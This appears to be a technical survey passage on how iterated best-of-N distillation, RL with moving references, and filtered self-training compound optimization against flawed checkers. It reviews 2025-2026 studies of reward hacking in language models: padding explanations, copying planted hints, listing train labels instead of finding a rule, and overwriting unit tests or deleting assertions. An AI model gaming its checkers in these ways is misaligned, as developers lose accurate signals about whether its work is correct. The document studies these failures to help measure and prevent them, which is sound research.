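Suppose that a developer distils best-of-N into the generator, meaning that they train it until a single draw has the same distribution as the winner of a best-of-N search. One draw from the new generator scores at most $s$ with probability $F(s)^N$. Doing this M times raises the probability to the power N each time, so

$$\left(\cdots\left(F(s)^N\right)^N\cdots\right)^N = F(s)^{N^M}$$

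and M rounds of best-of-N give the same distribution as a single best-of-$N^M$ search from the original base. A tournament works in the same way: if ten groups of ten players each send their best player to a final, the winner of the final is the best of all 100.

In the running example, the top-ranked exploit starts at 1 in 1,000,000 draws. Suppose the developer perfectly distils four rounds of best-of-10 and then runs a declared best-of-100 search on the resulting generator.

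| Stage | Equivalent draws from the untrained base | Chance of the exploit | Sum of stage divergences (nats) | Divergence from the untrained base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10 | 0.001% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Round 2 | 100 | 0.01% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Round 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Round 4 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Final best-of-100 | 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.2 | 12.8 |

The *effective n* of a system is the number of draws from the untrained base that would give the same selection as the system's training and search combined. Here it is $10^4 \times 100$, or 1,000,000, while the declared budget is 100.

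Sessa and colleagues designed BOND to use this multiplication. A single round with a large N takes a lot of compute, and small errors in estimating the quantiles matter more as N grows. They therefore use a small n, such as 2, and a *moving anchor*, a copy of the model that serves as the base for the current round. They train the model toward best-of-2 from the anchor, replace the anchor with the improved model and repeat. Twenty exact rounds would be equivalent to taking the best of more than 1,000,000 draws from the original base. In a test on summarizing news articles, with a new anchor every 1,000 training steps, the reward kept rising, while single-round versions with N of 4, 8 and 16 levelled off.

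Their practical version, J-BOND, moves the anchor slightly at every step and needs only one sample from the model and two from the anchor for each prompt. Google DeepMind used it to fine-tune several open models, including Gemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues see it as an advantage that nobody has to choose N in advance, but this makes the effective n harder to work out, because the only count in the training settings is the two anchor samples.

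*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that T rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning with penalty $\beta$ equal one round with penalty $\beta/T$, if each round reaches its exact optimum and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next. The exponents add up because a candidate's raw score is the same in every round. In repeated best-of-N, each round ranks candidates against a stronger set of candidates, so the exponent grows by a factor of about N per round.

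Adding exponents can still make a rare exploit common. If a checker returns 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, each exact round multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the checker accepts only the exploit and $\beta = 1$, fourteen rounds raise the exploit's probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to slightly more than one half.

### Why a penalty against the previous checkpoint doesn't bound the total

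Developers who budget in nats can't get the total divergence by adding up the divergences of the stages. In the table, this sum is 9.2 nats, but the final distribution is 12.8 nats from the untrained base. A round of best-of-N has a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so the stage-by-stage sum subtracts almost a nat five times, while the direct calculation subtracts it only once. The sum is too low because each stage's divergence is the average of that stage's boosts over its own output. The final output contains more of the candidates that the earlier stages boosted most, so the same boosts have a higher average there.

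The shortfall can be much worse when the stages change only one rare event. Suppose training raises an exploit's probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1%, then from 1% to 50%, and leaves the relative frequencies of all other candidates unchanged. The divergences of the two stages are 0.08 and 1.6 nats, but the direct divergence from start to finish is 6.2 nats. Splitting the same change into 100 suitably sized stages reduces the sum to about 0.013 nats. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so halving every step doubles the number of steps but cuts the divergence of each to about a quarter. With enough stages, the sum gets arbitrarily close to zero.

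Developers often have good reasons to use a KL penalty against the previous checkpoint, since it keeps training stable and the outputs sensible. But the penalty only limits how far the generator moves in each stage of training. Over many stages, the generator can drift arbitrarily far from the original base model without ever exceeding that limit.

Multiplying together the maximum factor by which each stage can raise a candidate's probability avoids the problem. If the five stages raise any candidate's probability by factors of at most 10, 10, 10, 10 and 100, the whole process raises it by a factor of at most 1,000,000. The total divergence is then at most $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8 nats, slightly above the true 12.8.

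Moving references are attractive because they improve results. Zhang and Zhang trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and replaced the reference with the current model every 160 updates, or 50 times over 8,000 updates. The model averaged 46.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.0% when the reference stayed fixed. The fixed-reference figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large compared with the differences between repeated runs in their main comparison.

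*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the limit of repeating exact best-of-n indefinitely. If each round's winner distribution becomes the next round's base, the process converges to a policy with no penalty for distance (KL divergence) from the original base. In the running example, this policy chooses the exploit every time. If each round instead mixes the original base back in, with suitable weights, the limit includes a KL penalty relative to that base. A developer can therefore benefit from repeated rounds while keeping the original base as a reference, though the result still depends on the strength of the penalty.

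### Where real training departs from best-of-n

The arithmetic above assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum, but Zhang and Zhang's results suggest that training can fall far short of it. Their penalty was $\beta = 0.01$, so one exact round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. That would make success nearly certain on any problem the starting model could realistically solve, and a second round would be unnecessary. Yet their model did much better when they kept updating the reference than when they held it fixed.

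Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning and best-of-n directly. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the true objective and trained smaller reward models on its judgments, to serve as checkers. They then optimized a generator against the checkers with both methods. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial generator, they fitted the true score with

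$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

where the coefficients $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ depend on the checker. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n formula held up well outside the range in which they had found it. They chose it from searches with up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted a later experiment with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the generator and to over-optimize it. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues point out that a generator can also change in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without adding optimization. But a small,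 well-chosen change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence.

For these reasons, the divergence of a trained model is a poor guide to its effective n. Under the best-of-n formula, 10 nats corresponds to about 60,000 draws, but a model that reached 10 nats by reinforcement learning may have undergone much less selection overall, or much more selection for one particular exploit.

The checker's score allows a better comparison. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the checker's score, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. This suggests estimating effective n as the number of draws the untrained base model needs to match the trained model's average checker score. The estimate would still be rough, because reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the checker's score than best-of-n did to get the same true improvement, but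 later reached a higher peak in the true score.

A newer study gives a reason to measure the total divergence from the original base. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They prove that the true gain is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true reward, $K$ is the divergence from the base, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past $K \approx \log(pM)$, further divergence can't raise this ceiling, and the generator may start to exploit the checker's errors.

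Aouad and colleagues tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-N and for reweighting the base by an exponential of the score. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 of them would support only about 12.6 nats. In the running example, the real divergence of 12.8 nats exceeds that limit, although the stage-by-stage sum of 9.2 would seem to fit within it. Their proof also explicitly requires the base policy to be *reward-blind*, meaning that its choices are independent of the rewards. A generator already trained on the reward model violates this condition, so the law doesn't apply if one measures $K$ from that generator.

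Real training also explores unevenly, which matters most for rare exploits. Suppose one round of best-of-10 uses 10,000 prompts, and the same exploit works on all of them. The round draws 100,000 candidates, so an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 has only a 9.5% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, the generator gets no direct example. If it appears once, it makes up 1 in 10,000 of the new training examples, ten times its share under exact distillation. Two developers could therefore follow the same training procedure and get quite different exploit rates.

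The algorithm GRPO exaggerates this pattern. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group in which every answer fails provides no learning signal from the reward, because all the differences are zero. With groups of eight, an exploit that occurs once in 1,000,000 answers would appear in about one group in 125,000. But when it is the only accepted answer in its group, it gets a weight of 2.6, while each accepted answer in a group with seven successes gets 0.4. So the exploit may go unnoticed for most of a training run and then spread quickly.

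Distillation adds its own errors. J-BOND compares each answer with only two samples from the anchor, which Sessa and colleagues call a crude estimate. Errors also arise when the model can't match its target exactly, and their form depends on the training method. According to Dai and Du, training on the selected answers tends to spread probability too widely, including over answers that fail. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few kinds of successful answer and may drop the others.

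Because of all this, a trained generator usually has no single effective n. One can still define it for a particular kind of output. If an exploit had probability $p_0$ under the untrained base and has probability $p_1$ now, its effective n is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\log(1-p_1)}{\log(1-p_0)}$$

which is about $p_1/p_0$ when both are small. Subsequent best-of-n sampling multiplies this number by n if the checker ranks the exploit first. An exploit that rose from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1% has an effective n of about 10,000, while another that training never found may still be at 1.

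### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base?

The maximum effective n depends partly on whether training can produce answers that the base model would practically never give. Researchers have mostly studied this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and returns the reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

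The trained models were better with one attempt or a few, but the base models caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to give some correct answers that its base model can already produce, but also makes it lose others. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems to check that the base models weren't just guessing. On the GSM8K benchmark, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that it solved.

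The crossing of the curves is evidence against a literal reading of the best-of-n analogy. If the base solves a problem with probability $p$, a generator that had perfectly distilled best-of-n with a correct checker would solve it within k attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{nk}$$

This is never below the base's $1-(1-p)^k$. The trained models could fall behind only because training had made correct answers to some problems rarer, giving those answers an effective n below 1. If the base solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the trained model in 0.1%, the effective n is about 0.05.

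In the same curves, Yue and colleagues found that six common RLVR algorithms all left single-attempt accuracy well below the base model's pass@256. As a rough average, then, the training raised accuracy by less than 256 attempts with a perfect selector would have. This modest average doesn't cap the effective n of a rare exploit, because a benchmark average hardly changes when one kind of output goes from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000.

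Some of the improvement may not require a checker. Dai and Du describe an experiment by Karan and Du, who sampled from a base model as if its probability for each complete answer had been raised to a power above 1. Their method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. Without training or reward, it roughly matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on the kind of task GRPO had trained the model for, and it did better over multiple attempts. An effective n estimated from accuracy could therefore overstate how much a generator has optimized against its checker. This kind of sharpening would tend to make a very unlikely exploit even rarer, whereas selection by the checker makes it more common.

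Cai and colleagues trained models past the base model's apparent limits. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points on average, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. Cai and colleagues' method first uses up to 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what the model can solve. It then fine-tunes the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and continues with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base model's. The teacher's solutions added information from outside the base model, so the result doesn't show that the reward alone would have been enough. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what models could solve.

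Both sides of the debate have mostly tested fairly small open models, and the answer may differ for longer training runs on larger ones. If RLVR only sharpens, every exploit in the trained generator was already possible under the base, and a developer could find it there by drawing enough samples. But a possible exploit may be too rare to find with a realistic number of samples. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually contain a correct answer given an astronomically large number of samples, and they rely on realistic numbers such as 128 or 1,024. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,024 draws. The running example involves only sharpening, and the exploit is still selected in 63% of the searches.

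If training can go further, effective n can become too large to be useful. Consider an exploit that needs ten unusual moves in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the base. The whole sequence has probability $10^{-20}$, so no feasible amount of sampling would find it. A checker that gives partial credit could reward the moves one at a time, until the generator makes each of them 90% of the time. The generator would then carry out the full exploit in 35% of its proposals, with an effective n of about $4 \times 10^{19}$. Testing the untrained base would not have revealed the exploit, so the developer would have to look for it in the trained generator.

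## What happens when generators are trained against flawed checkers

Training can make a rare exploit common, but finding out how often it does so takes experiments. Researchers need a task where they can compute the true objective, a checker with a known flaw, and ideally a second run that differs only in having a sound checker. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. Most scored one output at a time, without picking the best of several, so the exploits they found came from the trained generator and not from a search at test time. Very few also measured what a search from the untrained generator would have found.

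### Seven flawed checkers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score can be computed. A small program, like those that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool, allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so the researchers could compute every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true score rewards an explanation for naming the features that matter (recall) and leaving out those that don't (precision).

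They then built seven kinds of flawed checker and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact checker also scored every output, but its scores did not affect training. Before training, the model's true score on unseen programs was 0.731.

| Checker used in training | Its flaw | True score after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Recall only | no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
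| Sufficiency | asks only whether the named features settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Outcome only | ignores the explanation | 0.714 |
| Noisy | misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Outdated | lacks one of the program's rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Coarse | can't tell some related features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Language model judge | a language model extracts the named features | 0.865 |

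By the end of the recall-only run, the model received a score of 0.974 from its own checker, but its true score had fallen to 0.692. The model had learned to pad its explanations, naming an average of 7.4 features, up from 6.1. Training on sufficiency produced the same exploit. In one explanation from late in training, the model named eight features when only three determined the outcome.

With the outcome-only checker, nearly every output immediately got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. Noise made the training signal less precise but didn't create an exploit. The outdated checker scored explanations far below their true value but did no measurable harm, because it ranked them in nearly the right order.

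This suggests auditing how a checker ranks pairs of outputs before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues define the *selection error* $s$ as the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations. If $u$ is the share of training steps that carry any signal, the loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $\beta$ was 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. So the same amount of misranking did 2.3 times as much damage when the checker erred towards approval.

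The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The researchers made the fit after the training, using 13 runs. When they repeated the experiment with different software and models, overrating still did more damage, but the estimated ratio could lie between 1.0 and 10.5. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten repeat runs, but never more than 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, and none held up.

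All the final scores come from a single output per problem, so the damage is in the trained generator. But the experiment never had the flawed checker pick from many explanations written by the untrained model, so the results don't show whether 150 training steps had the same effect as picking from ten explanations or from a thousand.

### Why lenient checkers do more harm than strict ones

Suppose a checker always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, and a generator produces it once in 50 attempts. Each time it appears, training makes it a little more likely, so it earns reward more often. If the checker also always rejects a certain kind of good answer, training makes that kind rarer until the error hardly comes up. The generator can still learn other kinds of good answer. Search also treats the two errors differently, since best-of-n returns wrongly accepted answers and discards wrongly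 rejected ones.

The loop can start only if the generator can produce the bad answer. In one repeat run, training against the sufficiency checker did not significantly lower the true score of a model that started at 0.672. After more practice on the task had raised the model's starting score to 0.764, training against the same checker lowered that score by 0.087. A more capable generator can therefore be more exposed to a checker's flaws.

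Overly strict checkers can also harm training. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that rule-based checkers for mathematics rejected correct answers in unusual formats, while checkers built from language models were open to reward hacking. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on school mathematics in which false rejections did more damage than false acceptances. The errors in that experiment were random, which may explain the opposite result, because random false acceptances reward a different wrong answer each time and give the generator no stable exploit to learn.

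### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

A rising score from a lenient checker can go with more correct answers or fewer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives the condition that separates the two cases. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are exploits. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$, and its rate of change is

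$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

Correctness falls whenever $p\,\dot q$ exceeds $(1-q)\,\dot p$, that is, when the loss from a higher share of exploits among accepted answers outweighs the gain from accepting more answers. For example, if a checker accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are exploits, 42% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 80%, correctness falls only if exploits make up more than 47.5% of accepted answers.

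Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model's parameters tie different answers together. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, exploits and rejected answers. Each one points in the direction in parameter space that raises its group fastest. Under idealized training with exact gradients, the exploits' share grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

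The second term represents the feedback loop. It is never negative, and it grows as exploits become a larger share of what earns reward. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. It can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the exploits' share shrinks.

The paper also tests this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task is to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker tests only the last two. Every prompt contains a hint in which the last two digits are right and the earlier ones are wrong, so copying the hint passes the check. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but 2.2% were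 correct.

Training did damage here that best-of-n with the same checker could not have done. The checker gives all accepted answers the same score, so a search can only choose among them at random. If the starting model reproduced the mix of answers it was fine-tuned on, even an unlimited search would have returned a correct answer about half the time. But the researchers planted the exploit, so the experiment shows that training can amplify a known exploit and does not show whether training would have discovered one.

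The training record would not have revealed the problem. The paper proves that a run in which every accepted answer is correct can produce the same prompts, answers and rewards as a run in which many accepted answers are exploits. Telling the two runs apart requires information about correctness from outside the checker.

### Rules that only list the answers

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied an exploit that nobody had planted. The model reads descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker tests whether the proposed rule gives every train the right label. A model can therefore pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on, without finding any pattern.

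To catch this, the researchers use a second checker that renames all the trains and cars and applies the same rule again, which a real pattern passes but a list of names fails. They trained two copies of the open model Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the usual checker and the other by the renaming checker, with all other conditions identical.

With the usual checker as the reward, the two checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the usual checker's score kept rising while the renaming checker's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in their reward, so this is good evidence that the flaw in the checker caused the exploit, though it comes from a single pair of runs on one type of task.

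Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 such tasks to a range of existing models, with one answer per task. GPT-5 nano passed by listing on 368 of them, and the full GPT-5 on 4. Models without this kind of reinforcement learning never did it. The paper's abstract presents the exploit as specific to models trained with RLVR and names Olmo 3 as an example, but the released Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters didn't do it either. Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, did it 13 times. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

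GPT-5 mini listed trains much more often when it did more reasoning at test time. It did so on none of the tasks at its low reasoning setting, on 32 at medium and on more than 80 at high. The model never received the checker's verdict while reasoning, so it was not searching against the checker as best-of-n does. Still, a tendency in the weights can go undetected until the model uses more computation, and a test at the low setting would have missed this one.

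The trains exploit does not alter the checker. Helff and colleagues cite earlier reports of cruder behaviour in coding tasks, where models overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions, replaced scoring functions or ended a program early to pass the checks.

### Is hacking inherited or amplified?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates this kind of behaviour or only passes on what the base model already did. The two positions predict different mixes of accepted answers. If a checker only accepts or rejects, best-of-n keeps the base model's mix of accepted answers for each problem. Exact reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also keeps it, because it multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. So if training only passes on the base model's behaviour, it leaves the same mix as search does.

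Inheritance also limits how much more common an exploit can become. If 40% of the base model's answers to a problem pass, training can raise the probability of any accepted answer by a factor of at most 2.5, at which point every answer passes. But if the only answer that passes is an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, the factor can reach 1,000,000. So inheritance is reassuring mainly on problems the base model can already solve.

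The best evidence for inheritance comes from an experiment on MBPP, a widely used set of programming problems with about three tests each. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on those tests and another on about 105 tests per problem. The two setups were otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps each. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it publicly before seeing the data.

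The weak tests rewarded many wrong programs. The model trained on them received 8.4 percentage points more reward than the one trained on the larger set. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set and found that 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. Yet on held-out problems, scored with the larger test set and without selection among samples, the two models differed by only 0.2 points. The analysis ruled out a gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

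The model also did not get better at exploiting the weak tests. Of the programs rewarded in the first quarter of training, 14.5% failed the larger set, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. The figure was 15.3% in samples Zhang had drawn from the untrained model. On most of the problems with persistent errors, the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs as the trained ones. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth in exploitation, although one of those comparisons was too weak to detect a modest increase.

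Among these studies, Zhang comes closest to measuring what training added to the base model, because it scored samples from the base and trained models with the same tests. But training with either test set improved the model by less than 3 points on held-out MBPP problems, so there was little optimization that could have amplified anything.

To explain why studies disagree, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) argue in *Wrong the Same Way* that the outcome depends on the number of problems on which the checker accepts the same mistake. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a mistake on one problem can make it more likely on others, and rejecting it elsewhere makes it less likely again.

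A simplified version of their calculation shows which push wins. Training compares each reward with the average reward, which equals the pass rate $V$. A wrong answer gets a push of $1-V$ on problems where the checker accepts it and $-V$ where the checker rejects it. If the checker accepts it on a share $u$ of problems, and the model is equally likely to give it on all of them, the average push is

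$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

With a pass rate of 50%, training makes a mistake more common if the checker accepts it on 80% of problems, and less common if the checker accepts it on 10%. The pass rate usually rises during training, so the same mistake can become more common at first and less common later. A real model is more likely to make the mistake on some problems than on others, so the effect depends on what share of the mistake's occurrences are on problems where the checker accepts it.

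Li and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learns single-digit multiplication. There are only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly, without sampling or search. The checker accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, and they varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and 16.0% when all 64 shared one. In the shared case, results ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs.

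Other settings gave clearer amplification. With GRPO, the share of wrong answers among accepted ones fell by 10 points when the checker accepted a different mistake on each problem, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the same mistake on all of them. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a mistake no longer affected the result. This supports their claim that shared parameters cause the amplification.

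This result matters for repairing checkers. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted two mistakes on every problem, one common to all problems and one specific to each, and compared two patches that removed equally many errors. At a fairly high learning rate, removing the common mistake left true accuracy 38 points higher than removing the specific ones. At the rate their selection rule would have chosen, the difference was 8 points, and most of it may have been unrelated to shared parameters. The checker's own score stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer would have had no warning.

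A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the multiplication task, a strong penalty kept the mix of accepted answers close to the base model's, as the theory predicts. But when each problem had its own accepted mistake, training without the penalty was removing those mistakes, and adding the penalty lowered true accuracy from 98% to 82%.

This account fits the larger experiments fairly well. MBPP's weak tests accept different wrong programs on different problems, and Zhang found no amplification. Copying the hint and listing the trains both work on every problem, and both spread. But the theory predicts that training should have reduced the MBPP errors, and their share stayed flat. Li and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured how much mistakes are shared across problems in a large model. In their toy task, a shared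 mistake is one identical string, which is much simpler than a shared way of going wrong.

### Policies trained inside learned world models

In robotics, developers can use a learned world model for either training or search. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), planners do their computation at each decision, while Dreamer-style agents do it during training, on imagined experience.

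Policies trained this way find the model's errors. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot policy trained inside a video world model learned to move in front of a cube. This was a poor way to do the task, but the policy settled on it because the first version of the world model represented the movement's spatial details inaccurately. Further training in a refined world model produced more precise grasps.

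*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why such errors build up. A video world model generates new video partly from its own earlier output, so small mistakes compound until it may show a successful grasp where the real robot would miss. Also, as the policy improves, it takes actions that were rare in the world model's training data, where predictions are less reliable. Because of both effects, the policy can be rewarded for successes that would not happen on the real robot.

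Their results suggest that the problem is serious on long tasks. An earlier method treats its world model as a ready-made simulator. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, it raised average success on a set of simulated manipulation tasks from 40.5% to 50.9%, but success on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8%. Jiang and colleagues start some imagined episodes close to the difficult moments and update the world model as the policy changes. Their method reached 69.5% on average and 35.8% on the longest tasks. Since they also used a better world model, these figures don't show how much of the earlier failure came from exploitation.

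Planners exploit world models too, as the Wall task showed, but they have to find the error again for each problem, and they can observe the real world after every action and replan. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one control task, and suggests short prediction horizons and constant replanning as likely reasons. But in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), real feedback helped a planner that looked five steps ahead only a little. Without it, the planner succeeded in 23% of episodes, and looking thirty steps ahead raised this to 36%. The five-step planner's main weakness was comparing a short imagined path with a distant goal, so a planner's failures aren't necessarily exploits.

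None of these studies compares how far predicted success exceeds real success for a trained policy and a fresh planner in the same frozen world model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) explicitly limits its comparison to planners. Its system, RP1, makes the effects of training and search even harder to separate, because it searches at test time with a learned procedure for improving plans. Counting the plans that RP1 evaluates would leave out whatever optimization went into learning that procedure.

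### Training and search against the same kind of judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, comes closest to comparing training with search. The checker is a language model that is given a question and a proposed answer but no reference solution. In the training experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers and was trained to prefer the ones it accepted. After two rounds, the checker's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

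The judge was the same model as the generator, so training could have made it more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original judge score wrong answers from before and after training. Its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the generator's wrong answers had become more convincing. A control run that rewarded exact matches with the right answer showed no such inflation.

Search alone can cause the same kind of failure as training. Zhou had a smaller untrained model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick one using its own judgment. With one program per problem, the model's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the excess was 59 points, although the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

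The two experiments use different models and tasks, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. A rough calculation suggests that training didn't need a large effective n to produce a large gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If every mathematics question had the same 72% chance of acceptance, two or three draws would be enough to reach 94%. Questions differ, so the real number of draws would be higher.

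The gap also depends on how often the generator is wrong. The judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so its acceptance rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the generator's error rate. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap shrank to 9 to 13 points. The outcome also varied by chance. With a different model, Gemma-3-12B, the inflation appeared in three of five training runs.

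To fully separate the effects of training and search, a study would need to test both the untrained and the trained generator, each with one draw and with many, using the same checker and problems. The two untrained results and the trained single-draw result would give the trained generator's effective n for a particular exploit. The trained many-draw result would test whether the effects of training and search multiply, as the arithmetic for best-of-n predicts. None of these studies reports all four results.

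## Selection that accumulates in filtered self-training

A developer can also optimize a generator against a checker without reinforcement learning. The generator writes many answers, and the developer keeps those the checker accepts, fine-tunes the generator to imitate them, and repeats with the new generator. This is the same kind of fine-tuning developers use on human-written text, and it needs no gradient of the reward. But because the generator imitates only accepted answers, every round still moves it toward what the checker accepts.

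Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied an early form of this loop to a model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and they kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right. They also showed how close this is to reinforcement learning. The gradient of the expected number of right answers is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

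where the model responds to question $x_i$ with reasoning $\hat{r}_i$ and answer $\hat{y}_i$, and $y_i$ is the right answer. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers drop out. What remains is the gradient for imitating the answers that passed.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a version called ReST-EM on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the models wrote 32 solutions to every mathematics problem or 64 to every programming problem. With a pass/fail checker, a round ideally produces the current generator's distribution restricted to the answers that pass.

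### Pass/fail checkers and graded scores

Suppose a checker accepts all correct answers and all exploits and rejects everything else, and that fine-tuning reproduces the accepted mix exactly. On one problem, 20% of the generator's answers are correct and 1% are exploits. The checker accepts 21% of answers, so exploits make up 1/21, or 4.8%, of the next generator's output. That generator produces only answers the checker accepts, so the share stays at 4.8% in later rounds.

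On a harder problem, the generator might be correct only 0.1% of the time and still produce exploits 1% of the time. The checker then accepts 1.1% of answers, and one round raises the exploits' share to 91%. The filter does the most damage on problems that the generator can't solve, because there it accepts few correct answers alongside the exploits.

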